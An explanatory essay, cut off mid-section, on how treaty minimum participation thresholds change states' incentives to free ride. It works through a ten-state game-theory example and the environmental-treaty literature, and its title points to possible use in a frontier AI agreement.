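# Minimum participation clauses: how entry-into-force thresholds change the incentive to join a treaty, and what they could do for a frontier AI agreement

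## Treaties, free riding and the entry-into-force clause

A minimum participation clause is a treaty term that delays the treaty's entry into force until a stated number, share or list of states has ratified it. Until then, the treaty does not bind even the states that have ratified it. For example, article 68(1) of the 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas sets the starting date at "120 days after the date of deposit of the sixtieth instrument" of consent.

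Economists became interested in minimum participation clauses because, as well as setting when a treaty takes effect, they may change a state's reasons for joining. A state can often do best by staying outside a treaty and enjoying what the members achieve, which economists call free riding. A clause that makes the whole treaty depend on enough states joining may take that option away. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from environmental treaties, but states that wanted to restrain the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems would face the same question.

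### From signature to entry into force

A state usually joins a multilateral treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification, and signature commits it to little. When a treaty requires ratification, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, treats signature as a sign of willingness to continue the process, not as consent to the treaty's obligations. Signing does create one duty, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United Nations handbook on final clauses traces this duty to article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties.

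Ratification, the second step, is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, typically because their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify it. According to the *Treaty Terminology Glossary* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, these acts have the same legal effect as ratification. A state that did not sign can still accede, which replaces both signature and ratification with a single step. The high seas treaty, for example, closed for signature on 20 September 2025. From the following day, according to the United Nations' page for the treaty, states that had not signed could join only by accession. Since the legal effect is the same, "ratification" can stand for all of these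 acts.

Each of them ends with a document, the "instrument" of article 68(1), which the state hands to the treaty's depositary. The depositary keeps the original text, receives the instruments and notifies states of them. The depositary for the high seas treaty is the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, and the law lets the negotiators decide when that happens. Morocco and Sierra Leone became the 60th and 61st parties to the high seas treaty on 19 September 2025 (Mishra, *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*, 2025), and the treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties and 145 signatories (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026), so at least 62 signatories had not yet ratified it.

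Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids a state that has ratified a treaty from defeating the treaty's purpose before it enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. This duty is limited, because the state does not yet have to do what the treaty requires and so does not yet bear most of the burden.

### Ten states and a costly restraint

The burden of joining matters because many treaties aim at something that every state enjoys whether or not it contributed. A stable climate is the usual example. This cooperation problem can be modeled as a simple game.

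Suppose N identical states each decide once whether to show restraint, say by cutting a pollutant. Restraint by one state costs that state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Assume b is less than c, so no state gains by acting alone, and c is less than Nb, so the states together gain whenever one of them acts. For example, let N = 10, b = 3 and c = 10. A state that acts alone gains 3 at a cost of 10, a net loss of 7, so without an agreement nobody acts and everybody gets 0. If all ten act, each gains 30 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 20 each and 200 in total.

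Suppose k of the states form an agreement and decide together what is best for the group. Each member gets kb − c if they act and 0 if they do not, so they act only when kb is at least c. With these numbers, that means 3k ≥ 10, or at least four members. Outsiders never act, because b is less than c, but each of them still gets kb when the members act, without bearing c.

An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, with no outside authority to compel either. The payoffs for different sizes show where that holds:

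| Members (k) | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 18 | 140 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 27 | 200 |

With four members, each nets 2. If one leaves, the other three would each receive 9 at a cost of 10, so they stop restraining themselves and the leaver gets 0. Each member therefore does better to stay. With five members, each nets 5, but a member that leaves gets 12, because the other four are still better off continuing. The fifth member therefore leaves, and for the same reason no outsider joins a group of four. In any group larger than four, a member that leaves saves 10 and loses only the 3 it gained from its own restraint.

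The stable size is therefore four, and in general it is the smallest whole number not below c/b. (Agreements of one or two states also pass the test, but only because they do nothing and one more member would not change that.) The total payoff is 80 out of a possible 200. The six outsiders get 12 each and the four members get 2 each, so every state would rather be one of the six, and the game does not determine which four take on the work.

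The stable size depends only on c/b, so with a hundred states and the same b and c, the agreement still has four members, and it captures 4 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. Raising the benefit can shrink the agreement and widen the shortfall from full cooperation. If b were 6 in the ten-state case, two members would be enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable size would fall to two, and the ten states would get 100 out of a possible 500.

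### Where the result comes from, and how far to trust it

This line of theory goes back to two papers. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) looked for coalitions that are profitable for their members and stable against free riding. They found that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

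The ten-state game simplifies their models, and the exact number four should not be taken seriously. According to *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), much of the earlier theory found agreements of more than three countries unstable. In those models, members choose how much to cut, and when one leaves, the others adjust their cuts instead of stopping altogether as they do in the ten-state game, so the penalty for leaving tends to be milder. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reported that for a large set of assumed costs and benefits, stable agreements stay small and improve only marginally on no cooperation. The ten-state game also assumes that outsiders do nothing, but real outsiders may pollute more as members pollute less, an effect known as leakage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, noted that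 leakage strengthens the temptation to free ride.

Two assumptions are more doubtful. The game treats the states as identical, though real states differ, and it lets them decide only once. In Barrett's second model, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways they would not prefer to call off when the time came. He still found little gain when many countries are involved, so the one-off assumption is less worrying than it looks. The differences between states are harder to dismiss, because one very large member's choice can decide whether a treaty succeeds or fails.

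Members could pay other states to join, but payments alone would not keep the original members in. In the ten-state game, a fifth state would lose 7 by joining four others, since it would get 5 instead of 12. Its restraint would give the four 3 each, or 12 in all, so they could pay it the 7 and still come out ahead. But each of the four would then have 3.25 after paying its share, and could get 12 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco reached the same conclusion in their own model, where transfers can enlarge the coalition, even to all countries, but only with some form of commitment.

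Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted this "small stable coalitions" thesis with a rival from cooperative game theory, which holds that an agreement among all the countries can be stable. Much of the disagreement is about what the other members do after one state leaves. A state in the ten-member agreement gets 20 by staying and 27 by leaving if the other nine carry on. If it expected all nine to give up, it would expect 0 from leaving and would stay. But a threat to give up is hard to believe, because the nine still get 17 each by carrying on without the leaver.

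### How common the clauses are

Negotiators have been writing participation thresholds into treaties for decades. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, write that "almost all" international environmental agreements have them, including thresholds based on contribution as well as membership. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), which covers multilateral agreements in general, uses the more cautious "many", but neither term gives an exact share. The European protocols on nitrogen oxides (1988), volatile organic compounds (1991) and sulphur (1994) all have ratification thresholds. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) require both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of consumption or emissions.

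The strictness of these clauses seems to vary with the treaty's subject. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, an undergraduate paper, Diallo (2014) coded 74 multilateral treaties, 21 of them environmental, by whether they required only a number of ratifications or, more strictly, ratification by particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the stricter requirement. Diallo argues that human rights treaties exist largely to spread norms, which they do better if they take effect early, whereas strict thresholds protect states against free riders. The sample is small and the coding crude, but the explanation is sensible.

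However, the prevalence of these clauses is weak evidence that they reduce free riding. A multilateral treaty needs some starting date, and a number of ratifications is a convenient way to fix one. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, judged that the threat behind the clause, that nobody will act if too few join, is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It added that treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum, and suggested that the clause may coordinate states more than it gives them a reason to join. The high seas treaty fits the pattern of exceeding the minimum, with 83 parties on its first day against a threshold of 60.

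Still, the base game leaves out the clause. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* observes that the older models implicitly let an agreement take effect once two countries endorse it. With a real threshold, an agreement that falls short is void and does not bind even the states that ratified it. The other nine would then stop because the treaty had released them, whether or not continuing would have benefited them. Suppose the ten states write a clause that voids their treaty unless m of them join. What does a state now gain by staying out?

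## How the clause makes each ratification decisive

What a state gains by staying out now depends on how many of the others ratify. Suppose the treaty obliges every member to show restraint once it is in force, and the ten states decide at the same time, so each has to guess what the other nine will do. With a threshold of seven (m = 7), one state faces these payoffs:

| Other states that ratify | If it ratifies | If it stays out | Difference |
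|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | +11 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | −7 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | −7 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | −7 |

If five or fewer other states ratify, the treaty fails whatever this state does. If seven or more others ratify, the treaty enters into force without it, and joining would cost it 10 for an extra benefit of 3. The state is pivotal only when exactly six others ratify, because the treaty then enters into force only if it joins. Its net benefit is 11 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't.

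For any threshold m, a state's payoff is the same whether or not it joins when fewer than m − 1 others ratify, and it loses c − b by joining when m or more others ratify. When exactly m − 1 others ratify, it gets mb − c by joining and 0 by staying out.

The clause lowers the payoff from staying out. A member that leaves a group of seven gets 0 instead of the 18 it would get in the base game, while a member that stays still gets 11.

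### Where participation stops

If exactly seven states ratify, none of them gains by withdrawing, because its payoff would fall from 11 to 0. The three outsiders don't gain by joining either, because each gets 21 outside and would get 14 as an eighth member. Seven ratifications are therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The total payoff is 140, compared with 80 for the four-member agreement that is stable without a clause.

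The same reasoning works for any threshold from four to ten. A pivotal state ratifies if mb is at least c, which here means 3m ≥ 10. With a threshold of three, it would refuse because it would give up 10 to gain 9. Participation stops at m because any further state would give up c and gain only b.

In effect, the base game already had a threshold of four, the smallest group whose members gained from restraint. A clause lets negotiators set a higher threshold, one at which, if one member left, the others would still prefer to continue.

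*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* removes the built-in threshold by having members commit to a minimum cut in emissions however many others join, instead of deciding as a group whether acting is worthwhile. No agreement of any size is then stable unless it has a ratification threshold. A range of thresholds can work as long as the required cut is not too deep, and no equilibrium has more ratifiers than the threshold requires. The range does not always extend to full membership as it does in the ten-state game, because in this paper's model the benefit of further cuts shrinks and eventually turns negative.

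Treaties such as the high seas agreement usually end up with more parties than they need to enter into force, contrary to the prediction that participation stops exactly at m. In the ten-state game, every ratification beyond the threshold would be a mistake. More likely, many of the extra states had no reason to free ride because they expected to gain from joining, perhaps because membership gave them influence or because the obligations were light. So the pivotal mechanism matters mainly for treaties under which a member loses more by meeting its obligations than it gains from its own compliance.

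### Requiring all ten

With m = 10, nobody can free ride, because the treaty cannot enter into force without every state. A state that ratifies gets 20 if the other nine do too and 0 otherwise, and a state that stays out always gets 0. Ratifying is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than staying out and sometimes better. If all ten states ratify, their total payoff is 200, the most they can achieve. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, makes the same argument about emissions. Under a 100 per cent quota, each country compares a world in which nobody emits with one in which everybody may. With a lower threshold, ratifying is no longer dominant. When m = 7, for example, ratifying lowers a state's payoff by 7 if seven others have ratified.

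But weak dominance is a fragile basis for a treaty, because a state that expects even one other to hold out has nothing to gain by ratifying. The ten states' choices can combine in 1,024 ways. In one combination all ten ratify, and in ten a single state holds out and would gain 20 by ratifying. The other 1,013 have two or more holdouts, and all of them are equilibria without a treaty, because no state can bring the treaty into force alone. When m = 7, there are 638 such equilibria, each with five or fewer ratifications.

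These counts don't indicate how likely failure is, but they do show that states still have to coordinate when there is a threshold. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) explains that a threshold changes a game with an inefficient equilibrium into a coordination game with a set of better equilibria. In the paper's one-shot experiment, coordination often failed.

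Ratifying places a slight burden on a state even if the treaty fails. It takes parliamentary time and political capital, and under article 18 of the Vienna Convention the state takes on a limited duty before the treaty enters into force. Assuming that no state chooses a weakly dominated option therefore does not rule out the failures, because that argument requires ratification to have no downside when the treaty fails.

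Suppose ratifying costs 1, a tenth of the cost of restraint, whether or not the treaty enters into force. With m = 10, only two equilibria then remain, one in which every state ratifies and one in which none does. A state now ratifies only if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that all nine others will. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 72 per cent likely to ratify for the chance to be that high. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found a similar weakness in a model where people first choose whether to take part and the participants then bargain. The outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium.

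### Stag hunts and assurance contracts

In a threshold game, the collective benefit appears only if enough players take part. The best-known example is the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. If everyone hunts the stag, nobody wants to switch. But a hunter who goes after the stag while the others chase hares catches nothing, so hunting hares is safer.

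A treaty that takes effect only if every state ratifies it resembles a stag hunt with most of the risk removed. Suppose the ten states had no treaty, and restraint still cost each state 10 but brought it 30 only if all ten restrained themselves. A state that did so while another did not would lose 10. Restraint would be worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others restrained themselves was above one in three. If they decided independently, each would have to be about 89 per cent likely to do so. Under a clause, a state can commit first and need not restrain itself until the others have committed too, so a lone ratifier loses at most the small cost of ratifying.

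Fundraisers use the same device when they promise to return all pledges unless the total reaches a target. Economists call this an assurance contract. *Reaching for the Threshold* groups treaty clauses with these contracts as "provision-point mechanisms" that deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to show that a refund removes the fear of wasted effort but not the temptation to free ride. A resident gains 900 if everybody helps, including him, and 950 if the others build the dike without him. If he alone turns up, he wastes effort worth 100. The mayor can remove that risk by promising that work will begin only if enough people come, but a resident still gains more by staying home if enough others come without him. If the mayor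 instead makes the work conditional on everyone in town taking part, a resident who stays home prevents the dike from being built and gets 0, so he no longer has a reason to free ride.

A treaty clause with m = 7 protects every ratifier from paying for a treaty that fails, but it removes the temptation to free ride only for a state that is pivotal. With m = 10, the clause protects ratifiers in the same way and removes the temptation for every state. But it also has the weakness Tabarrok saw in the mayor's stricter rule. If every resident expects the others to stay home, they all stay home.

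The refund can make more failures stable. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) compares threshold games with and without refunds. It shows that, when players do not randomize, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one, and that refunds can create others. In the ten-state game, suppose m = 7 and only four states ratify. If those four had to contribute anyway, each would do better by staying out. With the refund they lose nothing, so none of them has a reason to change its decision, and the failed treaty is an equilibrium.

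Tabarrok's solution was to pay the people who had pledged if the project failed. In the ten-state game with m = 10, a promise to pay 1 to each ratifier of a failed treaty would make ratifying strictly better whatever the others did (assuming again that ratifying is free). If all ten therefore ratified, the treaty would take effect and nobody would have to pay. With m = 7, the promise would eliminate every equilibrium in which the treaty fails and keep those in which exactly seven states ratify. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that these refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, though he invented the mechanism being tested.

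In the 1998 paper, an entrepreneur funds the bonus and makes a profit if the project succeeds. A treaty has no entrepreneur, so a rich state or an international fund would have to promise the bonus. With m = 10, it would owe at most 9, if only nine states ratified. That is small compared with the possible gain of 200.

### Which seven?

When seven ratifications are enough, each of the three states that stay out gets a payoff of 21, while each member gets 11. All 120 possible groups of seven are equilibria, but each state would prefer one of the 36 that leave it out.

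States of unequal size face a similar problem. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) models participants who contribute different amounts. As long as no contribution is too large relative to its reward, any group is an equilibrium if it reaches the threshold but would fall short if any one member left. For example, if four states produce 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of emissions and the threshold is 60 per cent, the largest state can reach it with either the second or the third largest, and the three smaller states can reach it together. The two largest states together produce 65 per cent, so participation can exceed a share threshold even when every member is pivotal.

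It is hard to explain why seven of ten identical states would join a treaty and three would stay out. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, avoid this problem by having every country join with the same probability, which also allows for real uncertainty about whether a treaty will succeed. They cite Richard Benedick, a US negotiator of many environmental agreements, who objected to academics treating negotiations as mechanical. The probability can represent small differences in governments' preferences that other governments cannot see, so ratification need not literally be left to chance.

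Let p be the probability that each state ratifies and X the number of the other nine that do. A state is willing to randomize only if ratifying and staying out are equally good. Ratifying gains it 11 if exactly six others ratify and costs it 7 if seven or more do, so

P(X = 6) × 11 = P(X ≥ 7) × 7.

If the others decide independently, this becomes

84p⁶(1 − p)³ × 11 = [36p⁷(1 − p)² + 9p⁸(1 − p) + p⁹] × 7.

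Dividing both sides by 7p⁶(1 − p)³ and writing r for p/(1 − p) gives r³ + 9r² + 36r = 132. The only positive solution is r ≈ 2.18, so p ≈ 0.69. (Nobody ratifying, p = 0, is also an equilibrium.)

At p ≈ 0.69, a state is pivotal about 27 per cent of the time. Enough others ratify without it about 43 per cent of the time, and too few others ratify for its choice to matter about 30 per cent of the time. The treaty enters into force about 61 per cent of the time. The expected total payoff is about 96, compared with 140 when exactly seven states ratify. The loss comes entirely from cases where the treaty fails, because the total exceeds 140 in the roughly 35 per cent of cases where eight or more states ratify.

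Without the refund, this equilibrium would disappear. If ratifiers bore the cost of 10 even when the treaty failed, and restraint brought no benefit below the threshold, no state would ratify with any positive probability. Whatever p is, a state has at most about a 27 per cent chance of being pivotal, so its expected gain from ratifying would be at most 3.0, while its expected loss in the other cases would be at least 5.1. Palfrey and Rosenthal found more generally that every mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund and a higher expected number of contributors.

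The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

| Threshold (m) | Gain when pivotal | Each state ratifies with probability | Treaty enters into force | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 4% | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 22% | 24 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.52 | 42% | 56 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.69 | 61% | 96 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.84 | 78% | 139 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.96 | 93% | 181 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 200 |

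The row for four is closest to Hong and Karp's model, where no clause sets the threshold and members act once the group is just large enough to make acting worthwhile. When states cannot coordinate on who joins, that agreement almost never forms. A higher threshold helps because a pivotal state has more to gain, and because the treaty is less likely to enter into force without any given state. Requiring every state to ratify gives certain success in the last row only because the table assumes that every state would ratify if it were pivotal. If even one state would refuse regardless, a treaty with that threshold would be certain to fail.

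Inviting more states without raising the threshold makes each of them less likely to join. Hong and Karp prove this for their model, and it holds in this example too. If twenty states could join a treaty that needed seven, each would ratify with a probability of about 0.29. The treaty would enter into force only about 35 per cent of the time, even though twice as many states could ratify it.

Real governments ratify one after another and in public, which could solve the problem of who joins. If the ten states had to decide in a fixed order and could not revise their decisions, the first three would refuse, knowing that the last seven would then have to ratify, and the treaty would always start. But a state that has not ratified can usually do so later, so an early refusal isn't binding, and each government can wait for others to meet the threshold. Seeing others' decisions can also do harm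 when governments are unsure of each other's interests. In Kohnz's model, if some countries would never ratify, early decisions can lead willing countries to hold back, and the expected surplus is lower than when all decide at once.

### What the result depends on

This assumes that a pivotal state gets 0 if it refuses to ratify. Suppose six states have ratified a treaty that needs seven. They would get 8 each by going ahead without a seventh, so they have a reason to waive the threshold. If the seventh state expects them to do so, it stays out, because it would get 18 by staying out and only 11 by joining.

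Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. A member that leaves after the treaty has started gets 18 if the other six remain bound, and 0 only if the treaty lapses when membership falls below seven. A member that stays but secretly ignores its obligations also gets 18, as long as the others comply. Kohnz acknowledges that her model leaves out compliance. This is a large omission, because a minimum participation clause determines when obligations begin but does not enforce them.

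The mechanism is also weaker if some states would restrain themselves without a treaty. Suppose six of the ten would cut the pollutant anyway, perhaps because it does them more damage at home, and the treaty requires all ten. A reluctant state gets 20 if the treaty succeeds and 18 if it fails, so it still ratifies, but gains only 2 by doing so. If seven would cut anyway, it gets 21 if the treaty fails, so it refuses. Kohnz derives the general condition that a reluctant country will ratify only if restraint costs it no more than the harm it would suffer from its own emissions and those it expects from other reluctant countries.

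A failed treaty might also lead to a smaller one. Kohnz acknowledges the objection that the remaining countries would still cooperate after one refused, but replies that stable coalitions in such settings are so small that assuming no cooperation is close enough. In the ten-state example, though, a four-member agreement would give each outsider 12, which is more than the 11 that each member gets in a treaty of seven. A state with an equal chance of ending up in any of the ten positions could expect only 8 from the smaller agreement, so it would still ratify the larger one. But a state confident of being an outsider would let the larger treaty fail unless the threshold was at least eight, where membership is worth 14.

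## How negotiators choose the number

In the ten-state game, full participation gives the highest total payoff, yet few treaties require it. Kohnz cites the whaling convention, which needed ratification by 6 of its 14 signatories, and the statute of the International Criminal Court, which needed 60 ratifications though 139 states signed it. Why do states that would like to free ride accept a rule that limits it, and why do they then set the threshold so low?

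### Why free riders accept a threshold

Early models took the threshold as given. Rutz (2001), in *Minimum participation rules and the effectiveness of multilateral environmental agreements*, added one to a model in which countries first decide whether to join and then how much to cut. According to Kohnz, he showed that it could overcome free riding. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, let the countries choose the threshold themselves. In their game, the countries first set the minimum size of the coalition, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. Modelers have to solve such games from the last stage to the first, because a country choosing a threshold needs to predict what each threshold would lead to.

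In the ten-state game, if the states coordinate, exactly m of them ratify for any threshold m from four to ten, so choosing the threshold means choosing how many states join. A state that is as likely as any other to become a member has an expected payoff of 2m, which is 14 with a threshold of seven, 18 with nine and 20 with ten, so it votes for ten.

The state gives up very little by binding itself. Without a clause, even the free riders get only 12. They could not get the 27 that would come from free riding on nine other states, because a treaty that large would be unstable.

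In the equilibrium that Carraro and colleagues find, by contrast, the countries choose a threshold that binds but leaves some of them outside, and all agree to it "even when some of them do not intend to sign the treaty". Kohnz reports that they also derive conditions under which every country would choose a 100 per cent threshold. A partial threshold is therefore not inevitable, and the ten-state game can produce one only if its assumptions change.

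States would choose a threshold below full participation if each extra member added less than the one before. Suppose the first state's restraint is worth 5.4 to each of the ten states, the second's 4.8, and so on in steps of 0.6 until the tenth's is worth nothing. The eighth state's restraint then brings the group 12 at a cost of 10, but the ninth's brings only 6 at the same cost. A threshold of eight gives a total net benefit of 184, compared with 170 for a threshold of ten, so states that don't know who will be left out choose eight. The partial threshold is efficient here, although the two outsiders still do better than the eight members.

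The states might also choose a partial threshold if each overestimated its chance of staying out. With the original payoffs, a state prefers a threshold of nine to one of ten only if it thinks it has more than a 30 per cent chance of being the one outsider. If the ten states are equally placed, the true chance is 10 per cent. To prefer a threshold of seven to one of ten, it would have to put its chance of staying out above 90 per cent, when the true chance is 30 per cent. In both cases the state must overestimate its chance more than threefold, because one state's restraint is worth three times as much to the whole group as it costs that state (Nb/c = 3). If restraint were worth more relative to its cost, the overestimate would have to be larger.

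Ten governments are unlikely to all make such a large mistake, but one or two might have good reason to expect to stay out.

### Who gets to stay out

*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* gives two reasons why negotiators might avoid a 100 per cent threshold. Unanimity may be unrealistic, and every country would prefer a lower threshold if it could be among those that do not ratify. Weikard and colleagues develop the second reason in a model of unequal countries that negotiate the threshold before deciding whether to join. Requiring full participation would be efficient, but they find equilibria in which the threshold lets at least one country free ride. This can happen when a country has bargaining power over the threshold.

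The ten-state game shows how that power might work, even though its states are identical. If one state could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could propose a threshold of nine and stay out itself. It would then get 27 instead of 20, and the others would get 17 each. They would accept because, although they would rather have 20, 17 is better than the 0 they would get with no treaty or the 12 they would get as outsiders to a four-member agreement.

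Two states with this power could propose a threshold of eight and get 24 each, and three could propose seven and get 21 each. A fourth exemption would reduce the outsiders' payoff to 18, which is less than they would get in a treaty of all ten, so the powerful states would stop at three exemptions. Each exemption reduces the group's total payoff by 20, out of a possible 200. That is a fairly small loss if the exempted state could otherwise block the treaty.

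Under a threshold of nine, however, any one state may stay out. To be that state, the powerful state has to either convince the others that it will never be the ninth to ratify or negotiate a rule that they can satisfy without it.

Climate delegates' preferences partly fit this account. *Minimum participation rules in international environmental agreements* (Kesternich, 2015) uses a worldwide survey of delegates to examine which rules they favoured for a future climate treaty. Delegates from countries in transition wanted low emission thresholds, which would let the treaty start without them. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power preferred high membership requirements. Those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters, which is harder to explain as free riding because many of their own countries would presumably have to join. These are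 stated preferences, and delegates may have reasons for them other than avoiding costs, but they show that governments disagree about the rule in ways that models with identical states exclude.

*Sign, then Ratify* concludes that the threshold has almost all of its effect during the negotiation. In its model, a country never signs and then refuses to ratify, because refusing to sign is always better. The threshold therefore makes no difference at the ratification stage. But a leading group of countries can use the threshold to signal their commitment, which under some conditions persuades others to sign. The argument depends on governments knowing when they sign whether they will ratify, and they often don't, as the failure of the United States to ratify the Kyoto Protocol suggests.

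### Size against probability

If governments cannot be sure what they will do later, they know even less about what other governments will do. Because of this uncertainty, a higher threshold raises the risk that too few states will be willing to join, which the ten-state game leaves out. But it also makes the treaty larger if it enters into force. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) simulated this trade-off in *Creating a good atmosphere*, with countries ratifying at the same time without knowing how much the others would benefit.

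A version of the ten-state game shows the trade-off in numbers. The cost is still 10, but b, the amount a state gains from each state's restraint, is now equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, so its average is still 3. Each state knows its own b but only the odds for the others.

As before, ratifying gains a state mb − 10 if exactly m − 1 others ratify and costs it 10 − b if m or more do. So only states with b above some cutoff b* ratify, and a state exactly at the cutoff is indifferent:

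P(X = m − 1) × (mb* − 10) = P(X ≥ m) × (10 − b*)

Here X is the number of the other nine that ratify, and each does so with probability 1 − b*/6. Solving this for each threshold gives:

| Threshold (m) | Cutoff (b*) | Each state ratifies with probability | Treaty enters into force | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 40% | 57 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 40% | 66 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 38% | 71 |
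| 8 | 1.9 | 0.68 | 33% | 70 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 27% | 61 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 16% | 40 |

(Nobody ratifying is again an equilibrium, which these figures ignore.)

Seven is now the best threshold, narrowly ahead of eight. Raising the threshold from five to seven hardly reduces the chance of success, because states become more willing to ratify as the treaty they expect gets larger. Beyond eight, the number of ratifications required grows faster than states' willingness to ratify. Even with the best threshold, the states can expect only 71 of the 200 they would get if all ten always restrained themselves.

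Full participation does badly here because some states would refuse to join even if their refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. A state with b below 1 loses from a treaty of ten, and each state has a one in six chance of being in that position. If b ranged from 1 to 5 instead, the average would be the same but no state would lose. With a threshold of ten, all ten would ratify (assuming they coordinated), and the expected total would be 200. The most important factor is therefore the likelihood that some states would gain nothing from even the largest treaty.

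Kohnz finds the same divide in a model with two types of country, one of which benefits more from emitting. Each country's emissions cause one unit of harm to every country. If each high-benefit country gains less from emitting than the total harm its emissions cause, the best threshold is 100 per cent, assuming that all countries would emit without a treaty. If the high-benefit countries gain more than that, they will never ratify, and the best threshold is the lowest one at which the low-benefit countries are still willing to ratify.

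In her example of the second case, seven countries are each equally likely to be of either type, and a low-benefit country gains 4 from its own emissions. With a threshold of five, a low-benefit country would do better by staying out if it expected all the others like it to ratify. The threshold therefore has to be six, and the treaty enters into force only if at least six of the seven countries are low-benefit, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. If low-benefit countries can randomize whether they ratify, a threshold of five does better. Each then ratifies with a probability of about 0.85, and the treaty enters into force about 12 per cent of the time.

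These results don't give negotiators a standard fraction to copy. Black and colleagues describe the best ratification level as reasonably robust to changes in circumstances. According to Kohnz's account of their simulations, the best level as a share of all countries varies little with the number of countries or with costs, but it does depend on how benefits are distributed. In her own model, the best threshold rises with the number of countries but falls as a share of them. She attributes the difference to her model having only two types of country, so that every low-benefit country ratifies, whereas with a continuous range of benefits the cutoff for ratifying moves.

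Black and colleagues also find that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects. In the ten-state example, doubling the number of states to twenty and requiring all to ratify would raise the chance of success from 16 to 18 per cent. Twice as many states would have to agree, but each would need a benefit of only 0.5 to find the treaty worthwhile. Hong and Karp find that extra states make each one less likely to join, but they held the threshold fixed, so the two findings are compatible.

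*Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (Köke and Lange, 2013), a conference paper marked as work in progress, traces uncertainty about ratification to domestic politics. Negotiators agree on a treaty without knowing what the decisive voter in each country will want when ratification comes up. An election may change the government in the meantime, or an event such as the Fukushima nuclear accident may change public opinion.

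If such shocks affect all countries equally, either all of them will be willing to ratify or none will, so negotiators gain nothing from a lower threshold and should require every country to ratify. If the shocks differ from country to country, it can be better to require fewer. In this model, the best threshold maximizes the chance of success multiplied by the number of members required. When national politics is so unpredictable that each country is as likely to ratify as not, whatever the terms, the best threshold is about 43 out of 100 countries. The whaling convention and the criminal court both required about 43 per cent of their signatories to ratify, but this is probably a coincidence, since the court's negotiators chose 60 ratifications before they knew how many states would sign.

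### Trading stronger duties for more members

All these calculations hold the obligations fixed and vary only the threshold. Negotiators settle both in the same talks, so they could secure a high threshold by asking very little of each member. Bernauer and colleagues quote an example from Downs and colleagues (1996), who argued that the Mediterranean Plan won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased.

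*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* gives a model for calculating this trade-off, in which every member commits to a minimum cut. A country's payoff is aQ − Q²/2 − γq²/2, where Q is the total cut, q is the country's own cut, and a and γ are constants. The first two terms are the benefit, which peaks at Q = a because the model assumes that drastic cuts would damage the world economy. The last term is the cost of the country's own cut, and each further unit costs more than the one before.

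With ten countries, a = 100 and γ = 15, each country would cut 4 units without a treaty, for a total of 40 and a payoff of 3,080 each. No threshold can sustain a required cut above 16. Below that level, several thresholds usually work, but they become fewer as the treaty asks for more:

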